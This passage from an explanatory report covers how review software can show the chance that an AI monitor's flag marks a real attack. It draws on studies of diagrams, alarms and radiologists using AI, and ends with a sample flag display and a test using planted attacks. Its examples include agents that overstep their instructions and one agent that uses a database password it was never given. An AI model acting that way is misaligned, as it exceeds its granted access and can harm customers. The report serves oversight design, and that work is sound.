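Nearly all of this research measures whether people can calculate a probability. In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) note that researchers have almost always scored the answers as right or wrong. They also asked 86 doctors and students how certain they were. When they weighted each answer by confidence, wrong answers still outweighed right ones. But they used only percentages, so their study didn't test whether counts would make people less confident in their mistakes.

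Scoring answers as right or wrong also works poorly for very rare events. Steib and colleagues accepted any answer within half a percentage point of the correct one, which was sensible for their problems. For the invented company's 0.09%, the same rule would accept any answer from 0% to 0.59%. A reviewer who believed that flags are never real would be scored as correct, yet would have no reason to open any. The company loses money if reviewers skip flags with more than a 1 in 8,000 chance of being real, and an experiment scored this way wouldn't show whether a format keeps reviewers' estimates above that threshold.

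Reviewers also never need to do this calculation, because software that has the counts can add 9 and 10,000 and print the result. The experiments tested whether people could work out the number, so the gap between 24% and 4% is weak evidence of how reviewers who are given the number would decide whether to open a flag. Counts might still help them understand why the number is so low, and why it changes when the company adds a filter or a new model behaves differently.

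## Icon arrays and other diagrams

Adding a picture to counts can help people further, at least on average. The 2017 meta-analysis that found a 24% success rate with natural frequencies also covered problems with a visual aid. According to Fenwick and colleagues, people solved 47% of those problems with counts and 26% with percentages. Percentages with a diagram therefore worked about as well as counts without one.

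Results vary much more between individual experiments than a reader would expect from these averages. A diagram doubled the share of right answers in some experiments and made no measurable difference in others.

### Four ways to draw the same flags

A two-by-two table sorts the invented company's million transcripts by whether they contain an attack and whether the monitor flagged them.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
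|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 10,000 | 989,990 | 999,990 |
| Total | 10,009 | 989,991 | 1,000,000 |

The "flagged" column contains the PPV, 9 of 10,009. The table also shows the attack that the monitor missed, which the PPV leaves out.

A frequency tree shows the same counts as a series of splits. The million transcripts at the top divide into 10 attacks and 999,990 harmless ones, and each group then divides into flagged and unflagged. This order shows that most flags are false because the harmless branch is so much larger. But the 9 flagged attacks and the 10,000 flagged harmless transcripts are on different branches, so the reader has to add them to get the total number of flags. If the designer splits the transcripts by flag first, the 10,009 flagged transcripts form one branch, which divides into 9 attacks and 10,000 harmless ones. A further split can show the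 filter, which leaves 8 attacks and 500 harmless transcripts.

A unit square represents all the transcripts as one area. The designer marks off a vertical strip for the attacks, with a width equal to the base rate, then shades the share of each part that the monitor flags. The PPV is the shaded area inside the strip divided by the total shaded area. This works for a common disease, but on a square 1,000 pixels wide, the invented company's strip would be a hundredth of a pixel wide.

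An icon array gives each case its own symbol and colours the cases of interest. For the filtered queue, where 1 flag in 64 is real, the designer can draw eight rows of eight squares and colour one. An array for the unfiltered queue needs 1,112 symbols, or about 33 rows of 34, and one for all the transcripts would need a million. At one pixel each, a million symbols would fill most of a laptop screen, and 10 of them would represent attacks.

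Tables and trees work at any base rate because they show quantities as numbers. Unit squares and icon arrays rely on people comparing quantities by eye, which doesn't work when one is too small to see.

### Experiments in which diagrams helped

In 2009 the psychologist Gary Brase gave university students a problem about a medical test, with the numbers given as counts. Micallef, Dragicevic and Fekete (2012), in *Assessing the Effect of Visualizations on Bayesian Reasoning Through Crowdsourcing*, report that 48.4% of the 95 students who also saw an icon array answered correctly, compared with 35.4% of the 96 who had only text. With groups of this size, the difference is slightly too small to rule out chance. Of the students who saw overlapping circles, known as an Euler diagram, 34.7% answered correctly, which is no better than with text alone, but Brase had not drawn the circles to scale.

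*Visual representation of statistical information improves diagnostic inferences* (Garcia-Retamero and Hoffrage, 2013) reports an experiment on doctors and their patients. Half of the participants received counts and half received percentages, and half of each group also saw a grid of symbols. Accuracy was 26% with text alone and 62% with a grid, according to *Improving Bayesian Reasoning* (Ottley, Peck and colleagues, 2016). Hoffrage and colleagues add that counts in the text improved patients' answers and the grid improved them further.

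The best evidence on trees and tables comes from *Effects of visualizing statistical information* (Binder, Krauss and Bruckmaier, 2015). The researchers gave two problems to each of 259 pupils aged 16 to 18 at academic secondary schools in Bavaria. When the problems used counts, pupils solved 26% without a diagram and 51% with one. When the problems and diagrams used percentages, diagrams raised this only from 2% to 6%. *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* also concludes that trees help significantly only when counts are written at the branching points.

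Binder and colleagues found no difference between trees and tables, although the pupils had learned to use tables at school and were unfamiliar with frequency trees. Reviewers could therefore probably read a frequency tree without training. The tables in the experiment gave totals in only one direction, to match the trees, so pupils still had to add up the positive tests. A table that also gives the total number of flags would save reviewers this step.

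Icon arrays also seem to work better than unit squares. *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, a literature review, describes a 2019 study by Böcherer-Linder and Eichler in which people given an icon array greatly outperformed people given a unit square.

### Experiments in which diagrams added little

Micallef and colleagues tested six diagrams on a more varied group, 168 people who did small paid jobs online. Each person solved three problems stated in counts. With text alone, 6% of answers were exactly right, compared with 7% to 21% with the diagrams. They found no significant difference in how far answers were from the truth.

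They then gave 480 other workers one problem, in which 8 of 103 women with a positive mammogram had cancer. Some saw only text, while others also saw a diagram of 1,000 dots, one per woman, with outlines around the groups. When the text included the numbers, the diagram reduced errors only slightly. It helped more when the researchers replaced the numbers with phrases such as "a small minority". Hardly anyone then got the exact answer, but a typical estimate was off by a factor of about 3, compared with about 8 for text alone. People may do better judging a picture by eye than attempting a calculation and getting it wrong.

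The workers liked the diagrams more than their results justified. Of the 53 who answered a later questionnaire, 79% said the diagrams had helped them visualise the problem. In *The Lure of Beauty*, Gaissmaier, Tiede and Garcia-Retamero (2023) found that people choose between displays largely by how attractive the displays are, not by how well they understand them. If a company asks its reviewers which display they prefer, they may therefore pick the most attractive one even if they understand another better.

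Ottley and colleagues showed that the wording beside a diagram can matter more than the diagram. They gave 100 online workers the mammogram problem in counts, without a diagram. Only 5% answered correctly when asked directly for the final answer, compared with 27% when asked first how many women would test positive and then how many of those had cancer. A third version also replaced cancer with an invented disease and spelled out every group, including the patients the test missed, and 42% answered correctly. Differences in wording could therefore explain much of the disagreement between studies of diagrams.

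A second experiment compared six ways of presenting a problem in which 4 of 20 people with positive tests were ill. With the clear text alone, 51% of answers were correct, and adding an icon array to it made no significant difference. The best three versions were an array without the text, a longer text, and the same longer text with indented lines, with between 71% and 77% correct. But the longer text stated the answer, that 20 people would test positive and 4 of them would have the disease. About a quarter of its readers still got at least one of the two numbers wrong.

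Each version had only about 55 participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from adding the array. Even the gap between 51% and 77% was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

### Who gains from a picture

Ottley and colleagues also measured spatial ability with a test in which people imagine folding and unfolding paper. High scorers solved 79% of the problems and low scorers solved 47%. Among the high scorers, 96% succeeded with the array alone and between 90% and 100% with the longer texts, but their success rate was nearly 30 percentage points lower when they had both text and array, perhaps because they tried to match the two and became confused. The low scorers, who needed the most help, did about equally well with every version.

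Micallef and colleagues found almost no link between spatial ability and accuracy, but later studies support Ottley's finding. In *Why Combining Text and Visualization Could Improve Bayesian Reasoning* (2023), people with higher spatial ability gave more exact answers and made smaller errors. The format did not significantly affect how long people took, so a diagram may not slow reviewers much even if it doesn't help them.

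Engineers who review AI flags may well have above-average spatial ability. If so, Ottley's results suggest giving them either a clear sentence or a clear picture, rather than a paragraph of numbers beside an icon array. Binder's pupils, however, benefited from text and diagram together, perhaps because their diagrams contained the same numbers as the text, which made the two easier to match.

### Clicking on symbols and handling cards

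Letting reviewers interact with an array may not help them understand it better. *Does Interaction Improve Bayesian Reasoning with Visualization?* (Mosca, Ottley and Chang, 2021) tested this with arrays of 100 symbols. In the first experiment, 472 people saw either a fixed array or one with checkboxes that hid or showed each group. The fixed array led to 57% correct answers and the interactive one to 53%, a difference that could be due to chance.

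Only 43% of the people given checkboxes used them. Of those who did, 70% answered correctly, compared with 40% of those who didn't. The checkboxes may have helped, but people who try harder are also more likely both to use them and to answer correctly.

The second experiment, with 1,980 people, added other interactive features, such as labels that users could drag and text that lit up the matching symbols when users pointed at it. None significantly improved on the fixed array. People with high spatial ability gave significantly fewer correct answers with the text that lit up symbols than with the fixed array. However, the researchers reused the fixed-array group from the first experiment, which paid $1.80 rather than $0.80 and included an instruction page, so the interactive feature may not have caused the difference.

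People in this experiment also did better when the symbols for each group were together than when they were scattered at random, and the difference was clearest among people with low spatial ability. An array of flags should therefore group the real ones in a corner.

Physical cards produced much better results. In *Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Vallée-Tourangeau and colleagues gave people packs of cards, with one card for each case in the problem. The first two experiments below had 90 participants each, and the last had 40.

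| Numbers in the problem | Comparison group | Correct without handling cards | Correct with cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | Pen and paper | 52% | 73% |
| Probabilities | Pen and paper | 9% | 57% |
| Counts | Picture of the same cards | 52% | 77% |

The large improvement with probabilities is probably partly because the cards turned the percentages into counts, such as 12 cards showing a television in a pack of 20. The comparison with a picture is more informative, because both groups could see the same cards. But the experimenters told the people with the picture to keep their hands still, which may have made it harder for them to think.

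Several differences could explain why cards helped when checkboxes didn't. An experimenter introduced the cards in person and told people to use them, whereas more than half of the online workers ignored the checkboxes. People could also sort the cards into new piles, while the checkboxes only hid symbols without moving them. Videos of people using the cards support the second explanation, since those who solved the problems spent a larger share of their time rearranging the cards, while those who failed spent more of it holding or touching them.

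In a training session, a company could have new reviewers sort a pack of 20 or 60 cards for an imaginary monitor in a world where attacks are common, and then see how the piles change as attacks become rarer. The real queue would need 10,009 cards, which is too many to sort usefully.

### When one flag in a thousand is real

The experiments described here involved much higher probabilities than AI monitoring does. In the problems that Ottley and Mosca used with arrays, 1 in 5 people with a positive test was ill, and in the mammogram problem about 1 in 13 was. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a paper on how to tell patients about their risk of broken bones, says that a typical array has 100 human figures. An array of that size can barely show the filtered queue, which would have one or two coloured figures, and is too small for the unfiltered queue, which would have only a tenth of one.

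There is little evidence on how to display smaller risks. Micallef and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Dolan and Iadarola for the claim that arrays showing only the section of interest help people reason about low probabilities. But according to its title, that was an exploratory study of patients' preferences, and the display people prefer may not be the one they understand best. Showing only an enlarged section also removes most of the harmless cases, which are the reason for drawing the array.

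A single coloured symbol could make an attack seem more likely than it is, because it is the only thing in the picture that stands out. People often judge a risk by the number of bad cases and overlook the total number of cases, a mistake called denominator neglect. *Beyond Fracture Probability* says that arrays reduce this mistake by also showing the unaffected people. But 1,111 grey symbols around one red one could also make the attack seem too unlikely to bother with. Studies of 100-figure arrays can't establish which effect is stronger at this scale.

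For a company, making attacks look negligible would be the more expensive mistake, since a large underestimate of the PPV costs more than an equally large overestimate. Smaller errors would often not matter. If reviewers misjudged the array by a factor of 3 in either direction, as the workers in Micallef's study typically did when shown dots without numbers, they would estimate the chance that a flag is real at 1 in 370 or 1 in 3,300. Both are well above 1 in 8,000, the chance at which opening a flag becomes worth the cost.

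Reviewers also shouldn't have to count the symbols. In Micallef's study, only one worker got the exact answer from the dots without numbers. That worker kept losing count and eventually copied the picture into a drawing program to mark the dots already counted. A large array therefore needs a caption with the number, such as "1 of 1,112 flags is real", so that the picture only has to give reviewers a sense of how small that proportion is.

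### Training sessions or every flag

Diagrams are most useful in training and briefings, where people have time to study them and can ask questions. A frequency tree can show new reviewers why almost all of a monitor's flags are false even though it catches 90% of attacks. Two icon arrays side by side, one with 1,112 symbols and the other with 64, can show how the filter changes the queue.

Arrays can also show managers how much the share of real attacks among flagged transcripts depends on the unknown base rate. A designer could draw the filtered queue three times, assuming one, ten and a hundred attacks per million transcripts. The first array would have one coloured symbol among 626, and the last would have one among 7.

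There is much less reason to put an array beside every flag. A reviewer who reads 50 transcripts a week would see it 2,600 times a year, and it would look the same each time unless the PPV changed. It couldn't help the reviewer choose between flags, and the reviewer would probably soon stop looking at it, much as the clinicians in Ancker's study accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats. It would be better to show the array again when the PPV changes, for example after the company releases a new model or adjusts its filter.

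Developers who receive one alert every three months are an exception, because four arrays a year are too few to become tiresome. A small square array of 64 symbols would fit in the alert, but the company would need to know the rate well enough to draw it.

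## Showing the positive predictive value beside the flag

Review software can show the positive predictive value (PPV) next to each flag so that people don't have to calculate it. The display's usefulness then depends mostly on the fourth premise of the argument for better displays, that reviewers make better decisions about flags when they know how often flags are real.

### One number, several numbers or none

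A company could show the same PPV beside every flag, show a separate PPV for each type of flag or band of monitor scores, or grade flags with words or colours instead of numbers.

Unlike a single PPV, separate PPVs for high-scoring and low-scoring flags can change the order in which reviewers open them. They can also change where each flag goes next. Suppose 4 of the 8 attacks in the invented company's filtered queue are among the 50 flags with the highest monitor scores. The display could then show "4 of 50" beside those flags and "4 of 458" beside the rest. With the costs used earlier, any flag with more than a 1 in 43 chance of being an attack should go straight to investigators. The PPV for the whole queue is 1 in 64, so with that figure alone, every flag should go to a reviewer first. With separate figures, the top 50 should skip the reviewer. The company would catch about 0.8 more attacks,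 worth $800,000, for about $224,000 in additional costs.

Estimating a separate PPV for each type of flag takes much more data. If reviewers read 2,600 flags a year, spread evenly over ten types, and find no attacks, the company can be 95% confident that the PPV of each type is below about 1.2%. For all flags together, the limit is 0.12%. The types also become hard to compare. After 100 false flags of one type and 1,000 of another, the upper limits are about 3% and 0.3%. A reviewer who saw these limits might think the first type was ten times as dangerous, only because the company had read fewer of those flags.

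Words and colours avoid false precision, but reviewers need to know what they mean. OpenAI's severity levels show how bad the behaviour would be, not how likely the flag is to be real. So far, every alert from real traffic at the highest level, 4, has been false, so a reviewer who took "4" to mean "almost certainly an attack" would have been wrong each time. OpenAI gives the alerts it sends to developers a category instead of a grade, and tells developers to treat the category as a concern to investigate.

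### How people respond when they know the odds

In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) studied how people respond to warnings of different reliability. They rewarded participants for accuracy on a tracking task and for responding quickly to warnings. Participants responded quickly when the PPV was high and mostly slowly when it was low. At intermediate PPVs, their response times fell into two clusters. The change was fairly abrupt, with quick responses predominating at PPVs of 39% and above and slow ones at 25%, according to *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014).

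Getty's participants used strategies close to the best possible for the rewards on offer, so they were not being careless. Responding slowly to an unreliable warning left them more time for the tracking task.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found less sensible behaviour. They gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, and about 10% responded to nearly all alarms or nearly none.

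Probability matching wastes information. Suppose 75% of alarms are true, people can't tell which, and both kinds of error are equally bad. Someone who responds to every alarm will be right 75% of the time, but someone who responds to a random 75% of them will be right only 62.5% of the time. The loss is much worse when attacks are rare and harmful. In the invented company's unfiltered queue, a reviewer who matched probabilities would have less than a 1 in 100 chance of finding an attack.

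*Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2016) reports that, with real money at stake, people matched probabilities even when there was no pattern to find, but many rated the better strategy as superior after reading a description of it. A reviewer might therefore respond better to the instruction "open all flags of this type" than to a probability that they have to turn into a decision themselves.

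### The chance to check an alarm

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek came closest to testing a displayed PPV. They told participants exactly how many of an alarm's warnings were true and false, and varied the PPV from 10% to 90%. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm system inspected containers and showed a red light when it classified one as faulty. The participants had to decide whether to send the container for rework while also ordering chemicals. They gained two points for a correct decision about a container and lost two for a wrong one.

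Across four experiments with 256 people, what participants did about unreliable alarms depended on whether they could check them and how busy they were.

| Could people check the alarm? | Participants | Most common response when 10% of alarms were real |
|---|---|---|
| No | 56 | Ignore it |
| Yes, in about 8 seconds | 80 | Check it |
| Yes, in about 14 seconds | 60 | Check it |
| Yes, but with an additional task to do | 60 | Ignore it |

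Of the 35 people whose alarms had a PPV of 50% or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms when they couldn't check them. This was the best strategy for scoring points if the PPV was below 50%. Another 16 responded to some alarms and ignored others, which could not improve their score because they couldn't tell true alarms from false ones.

When people could check alarms and were less busy, they checked more than the points justified. By a rough calculation from the pay rates, someone who spent eight seconds checking lost about 1.2 points in orders, while someone who ignored an alarm with a 10% PPV lost only 0.4 points on average. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people considered a miss worse than a false alarm, although the two counted equally in points, and that the story about a chemical plant may have encouraged this.

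This is encouraging for AI monitoring because reviewers can check a flag by opening it. People who knew that nine in ten alarms were false still checked them when checking was easy. But reviewers at a company with more flags than it can read are more like the fourth group, who had too much to do and went back to ignoring alarms.

The experiments are also a limited test of displaying the PPV. All participants knew the PPV, so there was no comparison group without it, and all had practised on 100 containers with feedback. The lowest PPV, 10%, was about 110 times the PPV of the invented company's unfiltered queue. Checks took seconds and always gave the right answer, while a review can take an hour and still miss an attack.

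In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, people only partly adjusted to how valid a warning was, and kept responding to invalid ones throughout the experiment. Invalid warnings were especially hard to ignore when they were part of the display people were judging. If a monitor highlights a suspicious line inside a transcript, reviewers may therefore give that line too much weight even when a low PPV is printed beside it.

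### Graded alarms

In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed alarms that show how likely a problem is. In their experiment, which had only four participants, these alarms improved decisions only under a heavy workload. Wiczorek and Manzey ran a larger test in 2014, with 60 people and the same kind of simulated plant. Half had an alarm with a single red warning. For the others, the alarm split the same warnings into amber ones, meaning that a container was possibly faulty, and red ones, 88% of which were true.

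When people couldn't check the alarms, they acted on about 70% of the ungraded ones. With grades, they acted on 99% of the red alarms and 31% of the amber ones, and made fewer wrong decisions overall. When they could check, they checked 92% of the ungraded alarms and 92% of the amber ones, but only 37% of the red ones. In that case, grading didn't change the number of wrong decisions, but it left people more time for their other task.

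People reviewing an AI's work can nearly always check a flag by reading the transcript, so graded flags would probably help them mainly by saving time. At a company that can read only 50 of 508 flags, saving time would also let reviewers find more attacks. But the time saved with red alarms came from acting on them without checking, which was reasonable because most were true. If one in 12 of a company's highest-grade flags is an attack, the company could skip the first reading of those flags but would still have to investigate them.

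Adding more grades may bring little benefit. A later experiment at the same university compared four alarm systems. Participants couldn't check the alerts but were told how reliable each system was. Of the 14 people whose alarm had three levels of alert, 10 ignored nearly all alerts at the lowest level, only 18% of which were true. Half treated middle-level alerts like top-level ones, responding to nearly all of them. Many were in effect using the alarm as if it had one level of alert and a stricter cutoff.

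The system that led to the fewest missed faults overall had only one kind of alarm, with a strict cutoff and a PPV of 69%. On its own, it missed more faults than the other systems, but people responded to every alarm it gave. AI companies can't easily copy this, because attacks are so rare that even a very strict monitor will produce mostly false flags. But they can expect reviewers to ignore the lowest grade, so they should put a flag there only if it isn't worth opening.

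### What experts do with an AI's probabilities

A monitor could go further and show a separate probability for each flag. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's estimate of the probability that the patient had a given condition. Before starting, the radiologists read about the AI's performance and saw 50 examples of its output. Five experienced specialists supplied the standard for judging the answers, and the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

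The radiologists' estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's probabilities but became no more accurate on average. The probabilities helped when they were close to zero and hurt when they were in the middle of the scale. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with two errors, one of which is automation neglect, or giving the AI's estimate too little weight. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a newer experiment on how people respond to AI recommendations, also found automation neglect. If reviewers share this tendency, a printed PPV will change their beliefs less than a company might hope.

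The other error is treating the AI's estimate and one's own reading of the same X-ray as independent evidence. A reviewer and a monitor likewise read the same transcript. Suppose a monitor flags every transcript in which an agent uses a borrowed password, and 1 in 64 of these flags is real. The password is the reason for the flag, so finding it in the transcript should not change the estimate. A reviewer who counts it as new evidence, 20 times as likely in an attack as in harmless work, will raise the estimated chance of an attack from about 1.6% to about 24%. The display should therefore show what triggered the flag, so that reviewers know which evidence the PPV already includes.

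People may also change how they use an AI as they get used to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists who used an AI to look for blood clots in the lungs of real patients. Their disagreement with the AI fell sharply at first and then levelled off. They may have learned when to trust it or begun to agree too readily, and the pattern of disagreement alone can't show which.

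### Evidence before a verdict

A Google DeepMind study suggests that the other information reviewers see matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to fact-check AI-written sentences with help from an AI assistant that searched the web. They compared nine kinds of help on 280 sentences where the assistant was at most 62% confident in its own verdict.

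Without help, people judged 69.3% of the sentences correctly. Showing them a list of search results and quotations, with no verdict, raised accuracy to 73.3% and was the only kind of help that improved it significantly. This evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the assistant's hidden verdict was right, and did not measurably lower it when the verdict was wrong.

Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but they did worse than without help when it was wrong. People also relied too much on the AI when they saw a verdict with a confidence score, even though the score was fairly accurate and the display labelled it as low.

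In a later round, after people had gained practice, the evidence no longer helped significantly, and the full output with a verdict and confidence score made them less accurate. A display that helps new reviewers may therefore hinder experienced ones.

When people checked facts, the assistant's score was above 50% in most cases and encouraged them to accept its verdict, but a PPV of 1 in 64 encourages a reviewer to reject the monitor's flag. Reviewers who rely too much on that number will close flags on real attacks.

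### Telling people how often the AI is wrong

A company could instead show the false discovery rate, which is the share of flags that are false, or 100% minus the PPV. For the filtered queue, it is about 98.4%. This is equivalent to "1 in 64 is real", but it draws attention to the monitor's failures, which seems a poor choice if the company fears that reviewers will stop reading.

Disclosing error rates can change how people later judge a decision. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with mock jurors in a case about a missed brain bleed. When both the radiologist and an AI had missed it, half of the jurors sided with the patient. When the jurors also learned how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong, a third did.

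Those jurors were assigning blame, not reading scans, so the result doesn't show that error rates improve decisions. But the prospect of blame can affect decisions. In a 2023 pilot study with six radiologists, Bernstein and Atalay found fewer false positives when the AI's result would be deleted than when it would stay in the patient's record. Reviewers who know that the company keeps every flag may similarly escalate to protect themselves. A PPV on the record would show that closing a flag had been reasonable given the odds, which could make reviewers less defensive but could also give them an excuse for closing flags too quickly.

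### When an accurate number makes triage worse

A reviewer who believes that 90% of flags are real will open all of them. If the company tells this reviewer that only 1 in 1,112 is real, the reviewer will have an accurate belief but may start closing flags unread, even though they are still worth opening.

If showing the positive predictive value led reviewers to skip a fifth of the 10,009 flags, the company would save about $200,000 in reviews but catch 1.4 fewer attacks, which would cost it $1.4 million.

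Showing the PPV could be valuable at the next stage, when a reviewer decides whether to escalate. In the unfiltered queue, the lenient reviewer described earlier would escalate about 1,000 harmless cases and the strict one about 200. The strict reviewer would catch 1.35 fewer attacks but save $4 million in investigations, a net gain of about $2.65 million. If seeing the PPV made the lenient reviewer as strict as the other, this gain would exceed the loss from skipped flags. In the filtered queue, the lenient reviewer does better, so showing the PPV would help at this stage only if it made reviewers less strict.

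The experiments don't settle how likely the harm is. Manzey's participants knew that most alarms were false but kept checking them until they had too much to do. The AI reviewers in Lijo's test generally did what the stated error rate justified, perhaps because their instructions also gave the cost of a check and of an uncaught error.

This is a reason to print the possible harm and the required action beside the probability. Manzey and colleagues recommend clear, binding instructions where people can't check alarms and a miss would be much worse than a false alarm. Airline pilots, for example, normally have to follow every alert from the collision-warning system, however reliable it is. An AI company could likewise tell reviewers to open every flag of a certain type. The PPV would then help explain the rule, but reviewers would no longer use it to decide whether to open the flag.

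If every flag warns of disaster, reviewers will probably stop reading the warnings. Each warning should describe the harm the flagged agent could have done with the access it had. An agent that can only edit a test file doesn't need the same warning as one that can delete customer records.

Showing a separate PPV for each type of flag would also reduce the risk of neglect, because a low figure for routine flags would not discourage reviewers from opening rarer and more serious ones. But as long as a company has found no attacks, it has little basis for giving each type a different PPV. It could instead report how often each type uncovered an agent that overstepped its instructions. Such cases are common enough to count, and they give reviewers a reason to read flags that are almost never attacks. The display would have to keep this figure separate from the PPV for attacks, since the type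 of flag that most often uncovers overreach may not be the type most likely to uncover an attack.

Another solution is to show the PPV only after the reviewer has read the transcript and recorded a first judgment. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on an AI if they had to decide before seeing its advice. The delay would keep a low PPV from discouraging reviewers before they read the transcript, but it would not ensure that they combine the number correctly with what they read. In one of Agarwal's three designs, radiologists judged 50 patients without the AI and then judged them again with it, and the study still found no average benefit from the AI.

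Software could combine the reviewer's estimate with the ratio of attacks to false flags. A reviewer might judge that what they see in a transcript is 50 times as likely to appear in an attack as in a typical false flag. With 8 attacks for every 500 false flags, the software would put the chance of an attack at 44%. This avoids arithmetic errors, but the result is only as accurate as the reviewer's estimate, and few people have practice making such estimates.

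### A sample display

The best compromise is probably to give reviewers instructions before they open a flag and to show them how likely an attack is before they decide whether to escalate. The display below does this for one flag in the invented company's filtered queue, assuming that the company can read every flag in that queue and that reviewers recognise 80% of attacks.

| When it appears | Item | Text |
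|---|---|---|
| Before opening | Reason for the flag | At step 41, the agent used a database password that the user had not given it |
| Before opening | Possible harm | The password allows anyone to copy or delete customer records |
| Before opening | Action | Open this flag. Read step 41 and what led up to it, then the rest of the transcript |
| After a first judgment | Chance of an attack | Estimated at 8 of 508 flags, or about 1 in 64, not counting planted test cases |
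| After a first judgment | Uncertainty | Could be as high as 1 in 40 or lower than 1 in 626 |
| After a first judgment | Source | A forecast that assumes 10 attacks per million transcripts. Reviewers found no attacks in a random sample of 150 filtered flags |
| After a first judgment | Date | Sample read from 2 to 23 November 2026, with the current model, monitor and filter |
| After a first judgment | Other findings | In 12 of the 150 flags, the agent overstepped its instructions but did not attack anyone |
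| After a first judgment | Action | If in doubt, escalate. A missed attack costs about 200 times as much as a false escalation |

The upper limit comes from the sample. If reviewers recognise 80% of attacks and find none in 150 flags, the company can be 95% confident that the PPV is below about 1 in 40. The figure of 1 in 626 assumes one attack per million transcripts instead of ten, and the true attack rate could be even lower.

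The instruction to open the flag can be firm even though the PPV is very uncertain. A review is worthwhile if the flag has at least about a 1 in 4,000 chance of marking a real attack, so the instruction would be wrong only if fewer than about one transcript in 6.4 million contained an attack. At the top of the PPV's range, though, sending the flag straight to investigators would be slightly better than having a reviewer read it first.

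The PPV covers all filtered flags, not just those about passwords. If the 150 reviews were split evenly among ten types of flag, each type would have 15, and the company could say only that the PPV for password flags was below about 23%. Showing reviewers such a wide range would be worse than showing the general figure, because they might take it as a sign of danger.

Reviewers can also use the date to see when the estimate is out of date. The software should remove the estimate as soon as the company changes the model, monitor or filter, and show only the assumptions until reviewers have read a new sample. For people who review flags every day, the software could replace the source and date with a link after the first few flags.

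### Testing the display on real reviewers

Participants in these experiments judged chemical containers, X-rays and written facts. None reviewed a flagged transcript of an AI agent's work, so the experiments can suggest a design but can't show that it improves triage.

A company could test the display with planted attacks. It would randomly assign reviewers to see flags with or without the PPV, then compare what share of planted attacks and how many harmless cases each group escalated, and how many flags each group never opened. Asking reviewers to estimate the PPV would not be enough, because a reviewer can give the right number and still make the wrong decision.

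Large effects would be fairly easy to detect. Suppose reviewers escalate 80% of planted attacks without the PPV and 65% with it. The company would need about 270 planted attacks, split equally between the groups, for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. At five a week, this would take about a year. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% would require about 2,200 planted attacks, or somewhat more if some reviewers are much better than others. That would take one review team more than eight years, but ten teams each working at the same rate could finish in about ten months.
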